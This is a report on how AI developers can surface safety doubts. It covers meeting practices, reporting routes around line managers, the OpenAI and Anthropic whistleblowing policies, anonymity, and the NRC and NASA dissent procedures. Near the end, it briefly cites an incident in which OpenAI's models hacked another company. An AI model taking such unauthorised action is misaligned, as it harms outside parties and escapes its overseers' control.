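The day before a launch meeting, the lead asks everyone to estimate the same number privately in writing, such as the chance that more than 1% of conversations in the first week will contain a harmful answer. Each person replies alone, with a one-sentence explanation. The lead opens the meeting by showing all the numbers without names, then asks what could explain the highest and the lowest. Edmondson cites research showing that groups mostly discuss what all their members already know, and written estimates bring out what only some of them know. In a laboratory study, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) also found that when students could see one another's answers to factual questions, their estimates converged without becoming more accurate. This supports writing before talking, though the study did not test launch meetings.

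*The most junior person speaks first.* The lead calls on people in reverse order of seniority and speaks last. If a senior engineer has already called the model ready, a junior colleague with a bad result has to contradict them to report it. The hospital surveys support the idea that status keeps people quiet, but they did not test speaking order, so this practice rests on inference. Speaking first can be hard for a nervous newcomer, but letting people read out the sentence they wrote the day before makes it easier.

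In a *pre-mortem*, the lead asks the team to imagine that the launch took place three months ago and failed badly. Everyone writes down reasons for five minutes, then each person reads out one reason at a time until the lists run out. For the most worrying reasons, the team names a check that would reveal the problem before launch and a person to run it. Because the lead has asked for reasons, offering one is no longer disloyal. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave more reasons for an event when they took it as certain than when it was merely possible. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a pre-mortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Neither study tested whether pre-mortems reduce failures in real projects.

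Each launch review reserves ten minutes for dissent, in which the chair asks for the strongest reason not to launch on the planned date and writes down each objection and the reply to it. If nobody objects, the chair should not appoint a devil's advocate. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that groups containing someone who really disagreed produced more and better solutions than groups in which a member played devil's advocate. The slot gives people who already object a time to speak, but there is less evidence that it leads other people to object. Objections that the chair cannot settle need a formal procedure outside the meeting.

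*Blameless incident reviews.* After something goes wrong, the team writes a timeline of what happened and what each person knew at the time, using job roles instead of names. The team then asks why each action seemed sensible and which change to the system would prevent a repeat. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes this method. For the contaminated safety test, the team would ask why nothing in the data pipeline checked for overlap with the test prompts. Asking who loaded the file would give the person who knew most about the error a reason to withhold information.

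In an earlier hospital study that Edmondson recounts, a nurse in one team said the drugs were so toxic that mistakes were serious, so staff were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about them. A nurse in another team said, "You get put on trial!" Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined studies of debriefing and found that it improved performance by about 25% on average. The studies mostly compared debriefing with not debriefing, so the result is better evidence for reviews in general than for blameless ones. Blameless reviews do not excuse misconduct, such as ordering staff to keep a false figure.

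Pay and ratings can discourage people from voicing doubts even when meetings invite them to. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents.

### The same launch meeting, twice

The hypothetical team of nine meets three weeks before the chat assistant launches. Six members have seen the new result, which shows that the assistant gave harmful answers to 2.1% of fresh prompts. The line manager and two others have not seen it. The data scientist who found the contamination is the most junior person in the room.

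In the usual meeting, the manager says that the launch is on schedule and the safety test result was 0.4%, then asks whether anything is blocking the date. The most senior engineer says no, and the team spends 20 minutes on response times. Near the end, the data scientist mentions rerunning part of the safety evaluation, and the manager says to keep everyone posted. Nobody has lied, but the notes read "evaluation work continues" and the launch document still gives 0.4%.

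With the new steps, the manager has already asked everyone to estimate the chance that the harmful-answer rate will exceed 1% in the first week. The three people who haven't seen the rerun write 2%, 5% and 5%. The six who have write 55%, 60%, 75%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The average is about 52%, which nobody wrote, so the manager shows the individual answers. These make it obvious that some people know something the others don't.

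The data scientist speaks first and reads out one sentence, which says that the test prompts were in the training data and that 21 of 1,000 fresh prompts produced harmful answers. The colleague who wrote 55% thinks half of those answers are merely blunt. In Edmondson's study, a production team settled doubts about quality by asking outsiders to inspect a part without telling them what the worry was. The manager does the same, asking two people from another team to grade the 21 answers without telling them about the dispute.

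During the pre-mortem, someone suggests that the team's other safety tests may come from the same contaminated source and volunteers to check. In the dissent slot, the senior engineer argues for delaying the launch by a week. The manager then writes to the next level of management that the 0.4% figure is invalid, that the best estimate is 2.1% with a plausible range of 1.4% to 3.2%, that the team disagrees about grading, and that the product director needs to decide. The new steps add perhaps 25 minutes for nine people, or less than four hours of work in total.

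The second meeting works only if the manager wants to know about the team's doubts, because a manager who would rather not know can hold the same meeting and write the same vague sentence in the notes.

### When the practice becomes a ritual

A team can keep a practice long after it has stopped working. For example, people learn that an unusual estimate leads to ten minutes of questions, so everyone writes 5%. The pre-mortem produces the same list as last time. When the chair reaches the agenda item for dissent, they look round the room and write "none".

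When the slot for doubts stays empty review after review, people may be holding back. Suppose each of nine people has a 5% chance of having a serious doubt about any given launch, independently of the others, and always voices it. The slot would then be empty at 63% of reviews, so one empty slot means little, but ten in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. Teammates see the same data, so their doubts are not really independent, and a long run is less surprising than that. A lead who sees one should still ask people privately what they left out.

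The lead should also keep a list of objections and what changed because of them, such as a launch date, a test or a limit on the product's use. If a year of objections changed nothing, staff will conclude with good reason that speaking up is futile. In that case, dropping the slot for objections is more honest than keeping it. Banks described an organisation that dropped ineffective pre-meetings. Instead, one person collected workers' views, and machine learning identified the common points and the gaps.

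Measuring psychological safety can become a ritual too. Engelhardt said that his team had measured it directly only once, in its regular planning meetings, with encouraging results. He acknowledged that people knew what he was trying to measure, which may have influenced their answers. His team also once held an "anxiety party" where members shared their fears, in his case bees and getting stuck at the top of a roller coaster, and he thought it brought them closer. But closeness is different from psychological safety. Edmondson points to research showing that cohesive groups can become less willing to disagree, and people who have shared personal fears with their manager may still not say that a test is broken.

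### Why a safe team can still fail

The Sandoz trial raised psychological safety within teams, but it had no detectable effect on whether people said they felt free to speak their minds in the company as a whole. Staff had learned about their own manager, but not about the managers above.

Doubts also need to reach the people who decide on a launch. In January 2003 Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer worried about damage to the space shuttle Columbia, kept quiet at a meeting led by Linda Ham, who headed the mission management team. Eight days later the shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations* recounts that Rocha later explained he was "too low down" and Ham was "way up here", holding his hand above his head. Better meetings in Rocha's own team would not have changed the difference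 in rank between him and Ham.

The number of managers a warning passes through matters a great deal if, as in the earlier rough estimate, each has a 40% chance of softening it. Suppose that better meetings raise the chance that the data scientist tells the team about a doubt from 50% to 90%. The chance that the doubt reaches the product director intact then rises from about 6% to 12%. Removing two of the four managers from the path without changing the meetings would raise it to 18%, and doing both would raise it to 32%.

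The lead can help by sending the team's individual estimates and recorded objections up with the summary, so the director can see that six of nine people expect the assistant to fail its own standard. But any manager along the way can delete the attachment, just as Reinartz decided not to pass on the Thiokol engineers' doubts about Challenger.

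## Building reporting routes that bypass the line manager

A line manager who would rather not know about a contaminated safety test can keep everyone higher up from hearing about it. The data scientist then needs a reporting route that doesn't depend on that manager. Companies use six such routes, which differ in who hears the concern and what must happen next.

| Route | Who receives the concern | What the report sets off |
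|---|---|---|
| Manager two levels up | The line manager's boss | A conversation, with a record only if the company requires one |
| Compliance or safety team | Specialists outside the product's chain of command | A logged case and a review |
| Trained contact person | A colleague with time set aside for the role | Advice, help with wording, and a check that somebody replies |
| Anonymous line | Usually compliance staff, through an outside vendor's website | The same case as a named report, plus questions sent back through the site |
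| Board committee | Directors who do not run the company day to day | Questions to the chief executive, or an inquiry |
| Outside adviser | A lawyer or an independent expert | Advice only, and the company hears nothing |

A company that receives many internal reports isn't necessarily badly run. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Well-run firms may attract more reports, so the study doesn't show that opening a hotline prevents fines.

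### Choosing a route inside management

The quickest way to bypass a line manager is to go to the manager's own boss, who knows the product and can call the director the same day. If each manager has a 40% chance of softening a warning, as roughly estimated earlier, a concern that starts one level higher reaches the product director intact about 22% of the time instead of 13%. The gain is small because three managers remain in the chain. The boss may also have set the launch date and probably chose the line manager. This route suits an urgent problem that a busy or hesitant line manager has not passed on, but not one that the whole chain would prefer to ignore. It is easier to use when staff regularly meet their manager's boss, because talking to the boss then doesn't suggest a complaint.

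A compliance team, which checks that the company obeys the law and its own rules, can take concerns straight to the director. If one compliance officer passes them on and softens them at the same 40% rate, 60% arrive intact. But the officer has a conflict of interest because they work for the company. The US National Whistleblower Center, which AIWI quotes, warns that company lawyers must act in the company's interest rather than the whistleblower's. It generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department.

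AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) backs this warning with figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. Three-quarters of the people whose SEC cases succeeded had reported internally first, and so had the people in 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. These are different groups, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much internal reporting raises the risk of retaliation. A company also can't punish someone for a report it never hears about. The figures are a good reason to protect internal reporters carefully, but they don't show how likely retaliation is after an ordinary report.

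Compliance staff also need an expert to tell them whether 21 harmful answers in 1,000 is serious. In a narrow specialty, that expert may be one of the six people who already know about the concern, or the person who approved the original test. Sending concerns to the safety team instead provides the expertise without the delay, but that team may have designed the test. Either team is the right choice when the data scientist wants a record or suspects that somebody has deliberately kept the old figure.

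### The trained contact person

England's health service has tried this route on a large scale. After a scandal over patient deaths and neglect at Stafford Hospital, a 2015 review by the lawyer Sir Robert Francis recommended that every NHS trust appoint someone staff could take concerns to. These Freedom to Speak Up Guardians listen, help the person decide what to say and to whom, pass the concern on, and later ask whether anyone has answered and whether the person has suffered for speaking up. They do not investigate, but they can go to the chief executive or the board when managers stall.

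The National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in the English NHS, counted about 32,000 cases raised with them in the year to March 2024, up from about 25,000 the year before. Roughly one in five involved patient safety, and more involved colleagues' behaviour. About one in ten people stayed anonymous, so most were willing to give their name when they had a person to talk to. In about 4% of cases, the person said they had suffered for speaking up.

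The guardians did less for confidence across the workforce. In the annual NHS staff survey, the share of staff who felt safe speaking up about anything that concerned them stayed at about 62% from 2021 to 2023, and only about half trusted their organisation to deal with the concern. Confidence might have fallen without guardians, and there was no group of trusts without them for comparison. Still, the results fit the earlier distinction between causes of silence. A contact person helps people who are afraid or don't know where to go, but cannot make managers act.

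In July 2025 Penny Dash's government-commissioned review of patient-safety bodies recommended ending the National Guardian's Office as a separate organisation, while leaving the guardians in place in their hospitals. Without a separate office, nobody independent of NHS management trains the guardians or compiles their figures.

A Freedom to Speak Up guardian in the NHS works for the same trust as the managers staff complain about, and many guardians also have another job. An AI company copying this role would need someone who understands evaluations, has no part in launches and has time set aside for the work. That person is the best first contact for a data scientist who isn't sure whether a finding is serious. Visits also have to be private. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if a member of staff had taken training on internal whistleblowing. Staff at a company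 with that rule have reason to think that even asking about the channel is risky.

### Anonymous lines, boards and outsiders

On a two-way anonymous line, the sender submits a report through an outside vendor's website, ideally from a device the company doesn't own, and receives a random password. The sender can use the password to log in again and answer the case handler's questions. Without this exchange, an unclear report usually goes no further. The line hides the sender but doesn't change who reads the report, so a conflict of interest remains if that reader approved the launch. The line suits a concern that many people could have sent and that the recipient can check without the sender's help.

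A board committee is the right recipient when the concern is about the product director, the head of safety or the chief executive. Board members can demand documents from any of them. But the committee meets only a few times a year, gets most of its information from the executives it supervises, and may not be able to judge a disputed evaluation. In the running example, the data scientist should go to the committee only if the product director has seen the 2.1% figure and told the team to hide it. If nobody has told the director, the committee would just pass the concern down.

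An outside adviser can say whether a concern is worth pursuing and what risks the employee runs. The employee's own lawyer owes them loyalty, unlike anyone on the company's payroll. For technical questions, insiders can use AIWI's Third Opinion service to consult independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. They help select the experts. The data scientist could ask how much overlap with training data makes a safety test worthless, without naming the assistant or the company. AIWI recommends seeing a lawyer before raising any high-stakes concern internally. That is sound advice for someone about to accuse an executive, but it would be excessive for a contaminated test that nobody has yet tried to hide.

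This route is risky because the company may treat the consultation as a leak. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The three called this a pretext. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He also wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Another, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator, as Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Koch co-leads AIWI and wrote the piece with two co-authors to criticise OpenAI. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders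 can't tell which account is right.

A company that lets staff talk to outside evaluators should tell each employee in writing whom they may speak to and what they may share. An employee without such permission should keep questions to outside experts general, or take the details to a lawyer.

### Two companies' rules, clause by clause

ISO 37002, published in 2021, is the international guidance on whistleblowing systems. It rests on trust, impartiality and protection, and recommends that whoever runs the system have direct access to the top of the organisation. Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, has published best-practice principles that cover much the same ground, and AIWI used them to assess OpenAI. Applied to channels, the two documents suggest five tests:

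- Can everyone who might see the problem report it?
- Do the rules cover danger as well as lawbreaking?
- Can people choose between recipients, none of whom is judging their own decision?
- Can they stay anonymous and still receive replies?
- Do they know what a report will set off?

OpenAI published its current policy in January 2026, and that version was still on its website in July. Anthropic first published rules on reporting in December 2025. It rewrote its safety framework in February 2026. By July the framework had reached version 3.4, and its governance section includes commitments about reporting.

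| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | All personnel, including interns and contractors, though contractors should usually tell their own employer first if no OpenAI employee is involved | Anthropic staff |
| Which concerns | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that a model, product or service could cause harm | Possible breaches of the safety framework |
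| Who receives them | For safety concerns, the compliance team, directly or through the anonymous Integrity Line. For misconduct, also managers, HR, legal and security staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the framework, or at least one executive who does not report to that officer |
| If the recipient is involved | A conflict-of-interest check before misconduct cases, and none mentioned for safety concerns | A board member among the recipients if the report is about the officer |
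| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages and no access to technical data about the sender | Yes |
| What starts an investigation | A credible allegation that someone broke the law or a company policy. A safety concern leads to a review | Any report of a possible breach |

OpenAI's coverage is better, since the contaminated test fits at least two of its examples of a safety concern: a model whose outputs could cause harm and a gap in the launch process. The data scientist could send the finding to the compliance team, which would have to establish whether the product director had enough information.

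At Anthropic, staff might have no anonymous channel for reporting the same finding. Anthropic's transparency page lists three channels for staff: an emergency system for incidents in which people may be misusing its services, a forum for general concerns and suggested safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the safety framework. That framework deals with catastrophic risks, so thousands of mildly harmful answers a week would probably belong in the forum. AIWI examined the December 2025 version of the policy and called it partial for the same reason. Anthropic said that other policies, not yet public, covered lawbreaking and other misconduct.

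Anthropic commits to promptly investigating reports that fall within its framework, documenting each report and what it finds, and briefing the board every quarter. OpenAI reviews safety concerns without a formal investigation. That is reasonable when two informed groups disagree about a risk, but less reassuring when a required test never ran, because someone has to investigate to learn whether the test was skipped deliberately.

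The question of impartial recipients is harder for both companies. OpenAI prefers normal business channels for safety concerns, but it allows staff to go to the compliance team "at any time", so nobody has to try the line manager first. But the same policy also asks staff to raise safety concerns that discussion and collaboration are not resolving. Someone who already believes it is disloyal to go over the boss's head will take that as a reason to wait. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding that staff need not tell their manager before or after contacting Compliance.

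Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Responsible Scaling Officer both approves decisions to develop or deploy models and receives reports that the company has broken the framework. A data scientist who thinks a model was released without a required safeguard may therefore be reporting to the person who approved its release. One argument for this arrangement is that the officer knows the rules best and can act fastest, but speed matters most before a launch. A report that the company has already broken its rules is partly a report on the officer's judgement.

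Anthropic has reduced the problem. In December 2025, reports went to the officer, who was then co-founder Jared Kaplan, and reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. Staff can now choose another executive, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer's conduct. That board member does not have to be independent. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that the president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the board. Anthropic could therefore comply with the new rule by still sending reports about the officer to her.

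The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic's management. If one of them received reports by default and the officer supplied the facts, Anthropic could still use the officer's expertise while avoiding most of the conflict of interest.

OpenAI has not published a way for staff to contact a board committee directly. The compliance team decides whether to escalate a concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. In a survey published in late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that whistleblowers could report to a board member or committee. If that is still true, OpenAI should explain how in its policy.

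AIWI reached a similar verdict on OpenAI. It called the January policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published and judged that OpenAI had fully or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The remaining gaps included the lack of an appeal and of a separate path for cases involving senior leaders, and AIWI also questioned how independent the compliance team is from lawyers, HR and executives. AIWI had discussed the earlier policy with OpenAI and campaigns for companies to publish such documents, so it has some reason to praise a company that did, but its list of gaps is specific enough to check against the policy.

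Neither company explains when a conversation becomes a report. A data scientist who tells a manager that the test is broken may believe they have reported it, while the manager thinks they were only chatting. OpenAI tells managers to pass issues on promptly through its reporting channels, but this helps only if the manager recognises the issue. A better rule is to count any written message to a listed recipient as a report, even if it isn't labelled as one, and to require a manager who hears a concern aloud to write it down and show the person what they wrote.

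### What the other developers have published

The Future of Life Institute has also scored whistleblowing policies out of 10. In the July 2025 edition of its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), the ISO 37002 standard earned 8.35 and the best company, OpenAI, earned 3.56. In the November 2025 edition, Google led with 4.9, while OpenAI scored 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. These scores predate the current OpenAI and Anthropic rules, and they depend partly on what the companies said about policies that outsiders couldn't read.

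Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had a public whistleblowing policy, but pointed to its general code of conduct and several internal policies. The institute gave it 2 out of 10 for how easily people could find the policy. Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, still cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as a sign of progress, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) still counted Google DeepMind among the companies that had not published their policies. Google's private answers describe a fairly strong system, in which staff can report to an external third party and raise safety concerns even when no specific policy has been broken, but job applicants have no way to confirm this.

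Of the five American companies, only Meta did not answer the institute's survey. The institute gave Meta 8 out of 10 for making its policy easy to find, while AIWI listed the policy as unpublished. The two assessments probably differ because AIWI asks for a document that sets out who may report, who investigates and how independent the investigators are, and a company can have an accessible page on reporting that covers none of this.

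By its own account, xAI had a private policy in 2025 that covered only violations of laws and regulations. Staff could report anonymously to a manager, HR, the legal department or an authority, but the policy did not specify any technical protection for their identity. The data scientist with the contaminated test would have had no channel, since nothing in the case is clearly illegal. California law has since required large developers to provide an anonymous channel for some safety reports, but AIWI found no published xAI policy in January 2026.

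Microsoft's safety framework allows anonymous reporting, and the company also publishes a general code of conduct with a reporting line. The institute did not score it. At all four companies, staff who want to know who would read their report have to ask, and AIWI's earlier interviews show that some are afraid to.

### From six suspects to two

Suppose six people have seen the 2.1% figure, and one of them reports it through an anonymous line. A line manager who receives the report and has no other information has a one-in-six chance of guessing who sent it.

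If the report mentions that the first run stopped after 400 prompts and had to start again, a fact known only to the data scientist and the colleague who ran the test with them, the manager has a one in two chance of guessing who wrote it. The detail is easy to include because it seems harmless and makes the report more convincing. If the data scientist has also complained about the test in a meeting, the manager will hardly need to guess. Company records can also help identify the reporter. If the logs show that only four of the six opened the results file, the manager can rule out the other two, whatever the report leaves out.

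No reporting software can stop the content of a report from identifying its sender. OpenAI says it cannot use the Integrity Line's technical data to identify a sender, but this only protects against someone tracing the message. The best rule in either company's documents is in the part of OpenAI's policy that applies in the European Union. OpenAI promises not to disclose any information from which someone could directly or indirectly deduce the reporter's identity, unless the reporter consents or the law requires it. Elsewhere, it promises to share information only with a limited number of people who need to know it. The European wording would cover the 400 prompts, and OpenAI could apply it everywhere.

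The sender can do more than the company to protect their own anonymity. A useful anonymous report states exactly where to look and reveals as little as possible about how the sender knows. In this case it might read: "The prompts in the chat assistant's safety test were also in its training data, so the 0.4% figure in the launch document is unreliable. The product director may not know. Please compare the two sets of prompts, and test the model on new ones, before the launch in three weeks."

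This version omits the rerun. Anyone with access to both the training data and the test prompts could have written it, and if that is 40 people, the chance of correctly guessing the sender falls to 2.5%. The sender leaves out the most alarming number, 2.1%, but the recipient can produce a new one by running the test. A report that said only "I'm worried about safety testing" would protect the sender but give the recipient nothing to check, and OpenAI warns that it may not be able to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague.

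The sender should also say where files are instead of attaching them, because a file can contain names or an editing history, or be a version that only one person downloaded. Copying files out of the company's systems can be a separate problem, since OpenAI treats taking documents outside its systems as misconduct unless the law protects it. It is also unwise to send the report the morning after an argument about the test, although with three weeks to launch the sender cannot wait long.

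An anonymous report is harder to trace when many people have seen the information in it, so developers can share that information widely before anyone has a concern. Anthropic promises to share its full, unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. If one of them anonymously reports that the public version hides something important, at least 200 people could have sent the message. A product team could do the same on a smaller scale by giving everyone who works on a launch access to the raw test results, not just the summary.

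The person who receives the report has to assume that its wording could identify the reporter. They should not forward it, even to a trusted manager, and should write their own request instead. If they ask one team, days before a launch, whether its safety test is contaminated, that team will know that somebody has talked. Asking every team with a launch that month to compare its test prompts with its training data reveals much less. If the company makes this comparison before every launch, the request reveals nothing, and the comparison also catches contamination that nobody reported.

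Before using any detail from the report, the recipient should ask the sender through the reporting channel how many people know it, since the sender can usually tell and a compliance officer usually can't. The recipient should also ask whether the sender has already raised the matter with anyone, and whether they would accept a confidential conversation. If the sender has already told the line manager, the recipient should say plainly that anonymity probably won't hold. A named report may then be safer, with only one or two people knowing the name and a written record of the company's promise of protection.

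## Deciding what to do with a concern once it arrives

Suppose a compliance officer receives the data scientist's report about the contaminated safety test 21 days before the chat assistant launches. The officer promises an answer within 30 days and gives it on day 30, nine days after the launch. By then the assistant has held about 640,000 conversations and, at a failure rate of 2.1%, given about 13,500 harmful answers.

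Thirty days is a reasonable time to find out whether someone broke a rule but a poor deadline for deciding whether a product is safe to launch, so a company that wants to hear about both kinds of problem needs a separate procedure for each.

### Safety concerns and misconduct at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. If an investigation follows, the investigator and the appropriate manager agree on the outcome, including any discipline. The person who made the report hears back within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances, though they may only get an update. After some types of cases, such as harassment, OpenAI may contact the person 30 to 45 days later to ask about retaliation.

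Such an investigation looks back at what somebody did. The accused person deserves a fair hearing, and a few weeks' delay doesn't change the facts. But the contaminated test raises the question of whether a 2.1% failure rate is acceptable, and the answer loses most of its value on launch day. An investigator may also have good reason to keep witnesses apart, while the people who know the test need to discuss a technical question together.

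When someone raises a safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team reviews whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and tells the person when the review is over. The deadlines of two business days and 30 days apply only to misconduct. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises to help ensure "timely consideration", and its policy provides no way to pause a launch during the review or appeal the result.

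The policy lets a reviewer close a case once a decision "is being made with appropriate stakeholder involvement". In the running example, the director is already due to attend a scheduled launch review, so a hurried reviewer could close the case while the 0.4% figure is still in the launch document. The reviewer should wait until the director has confirmed in writing that they have seen the 2.1% figure.

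Anthropic investigates every report under its safety framework and briefs its board each quarter, so its directors should learn of reports that a compliance team might have kept to itself. But a briefing can come three months after a report, which in the running example would be ten weeks after the launch. Quarterly briefings could help directors notice that managers keep ignoring reports, but they would come too late to stop this assistant's launch.

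### The nuclear regulator's dissent programme

Government agencies that deal with dangerous technology have had formal procedures for technical dissent for much longer. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, an employee who disagrees with a draft under review can file a non-concurrence. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a Differing Professional Opinion.

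Under rules the NRC approved in July 2023 (NRC, 2023), the person who files an opinion describes the position they dispute and what could happen if the agency keeps it. They also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. A programme manager screens the form within 10 business days and may spend another 10 trying to get the two sides to agree. If that fails, the agency has 10 more business days to set up a panel, normally of three people, including one from the dissenter's list of names. The chair can't be the dissenter's manager or that manager's boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped form the disputed position.

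The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the dissenter to agree to it, which helps keep the review on the concern the dissenter raised. The panel should not consider the dissenter's qualifications or motives. It has 75 business days to report. The head of the office that took the disputed position then has 30 business days to decide and explain the decision in writing, and may reject the panel's advice. Allegations of misconduct go to the agency's inspector general instead.

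These targets add up to 135 business days, or 27 weeks. An employee who is still dissatisfied has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the agency's top manager, who aims to answer within 77 business days. In the running example, the first decision would come 24 weeks after the launch. The NRC allows faster handling of urgent issues, but its normal timetable suits a position that may stand for years.

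Few people use the procedure. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, worked out from the numbering of published cases that staff filed fewer than a dozen opinions a year, in an agency of about 3,000 people. Cases can also be slow. In November 2008, Leeds appointed three people to consider an opinion about how the agency was closing a reactor safety issue (*Ad Hoc Review Panel*, 2008). Papers from the appeal are dated July 2009, more than eight months later (NRC, 2010).

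A dissenting opinion can be rejected and still turn up problems. In one case, the owner of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona had asked to keep running for up to 62 days with an emergency diesel generator out of service. *NRC's Decision Making*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), reports that the review panel included one of the dissenter's nominees and three people chosen by management. A majority sided with management, but the panel also listed 18 observations about how the agency had handled the approvals. UCS, where Lochbaum worked, is a campaign group that often criticises the NRC, but its complaint that management chose most of the panel is still reasonable. A fairer method would be for the dissenter and the decision-maker to name one reviewer each, and for those two to choose the third.

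Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, collected more than 400 complaints about both procedures from the agency's own staff, using interviews, surveys and written comments. People who had filed a dissent mostly doubted that the process worked, and their worries included whether reviewers were independent and competent. Those who had to decide the cases mostly complained about the hours it took. The agency's tracking data confirmed that cases were slow, but the agency had no data to check the other complaints. Senior managers nevertheless agreed that filing should not become harder and that the agency should spend less time on minor issues.

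A formal procedure also doesn't remove fear. In a 2015 staff survey that Lochbaum quotes, 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone in the past year who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view. The agency's own study, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that perceptions of reprisal might be keeping staff from speaking up, though the data didn't conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive.

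### NASA after Columbia

On 17 January 2003, NASA engineers noticed that debris had struck the space shuttle Columbia during its launch the day before, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*. They were worried, but managers declined to obtain images of the shuttle in orbit that might have shown the damage. Columbia broke up 15 days after the engineers noticed the strike. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* cites the decision not to obtain images and the Challenger launch as examples of dissent that did not reach decision-makers at the right level.

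NASA's remedy was a right of appeal. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, archived in 2008, a dissenter presented the case in a memorandum or in person. Managers then had to document their decision, give it to the dissenter and add it to the project's record. A dissenter who disliked the outcome or the process could appeal to the next level of management, and if necessary to the head of the agency. NASA (2020) later changed the name from "dissenting opinion" to "formal dissent".

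Appealing to a manager two levels up may not help, because that manager may be under the same pressure to launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) therefore recommended an independent technical authority that alone could waive technical standards, was funded directly by headquarters and had no responsibility for schedule or cost. Under the board's proposal, the project manager who repeatedly waived the booster constraint before the Challenger accident could not have done so. NASA has since divided technical authority among its engineering, safety and medical chiefs.

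It is hard to know whether these changes made missions safer. NASA has pointed to numerous cases in which a dissent led to a safer mission, but Harrison found that the agency measured its process only through questions in safety culture surveys. Without a count of dissents and their outcomes, outsiders can't tell how often the process works.

### Seven steps in 21 days

An AI company can use an independent reviewer and written reasons, as the NRC does, and keep decisions about technical waivers separate from the schedule, as NASA does, but it has to complete the process within days.

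The procedure begins with an acknowledgement on the next working day, because staff who expect speaking up to be futile will take a long silence as confirmation. The acknowledgement should name the person handling the concern, give a deadline for the decision, and restate the concern in two or three sentences so the sender can correct it.

The recipient and a technical colleague then sort the concern by severity and by how soon it could harm somebody. They can ask the sender to rate it too, as the NRC does, and explain their reasons if they rate it lower. The deadlines below are an untested starting point. They are in calendar days because launches are scheduled that way.

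| Severity | Example | Review starts | Decision due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A model already in use gives practical help with making a weapon | Same day | Within 24 hours, with access restricted until then |
| High | The safety evidence behind a launch is invalid | Within 2 days | Within 10 days, and at least 7 days before launch |
| Medium | A safeguard fails in rare cases and the harm would be mild | Within 7 days | Within 30 days, and before launch |
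| Low | A test that no pending decision relies on could be better | Within 14 days | Within 60 days |

The contaminated test is a high-severity concern. The seven days before launch leave time for an appeal and perhaps for a repair.

The reviewer has to understand safety testing and have no stake in the launch, which rules out anyone who works on the product, reports to the product director or earns a bonus when the assistant ships. One reviewer will usually do, and the data scientist should be able to suggest names and object to a choice. Finding anyone suitable may be the hard part. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lost 510 employees in 16 months, many of them senior experts. An organisation that loses its experts also loses its independent reviewers, and a small AI company may never have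 had enough of them.

Outside evaluators can fill the gap if they already have access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had hacked another company. Six days would fit within the 10-day limit, but the evaluators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The paper recommends agreeing access rights and security rules in advance. A company three weeks from launch would have no time to negotiate them.

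The next decision is whether to hold the launch. The head of compliance or safety should be able to impose a hold for any high or critical concern. During a hold, work on the product continues, but the product cannot get final approval until the director has decided about the concern. A hold imposed on day 1 causes almost no disruption, because the planned launch is still 20 days away. The disruption grows as the date approaches, which is a reason to tell staff to report early, even with incomplete evidence.

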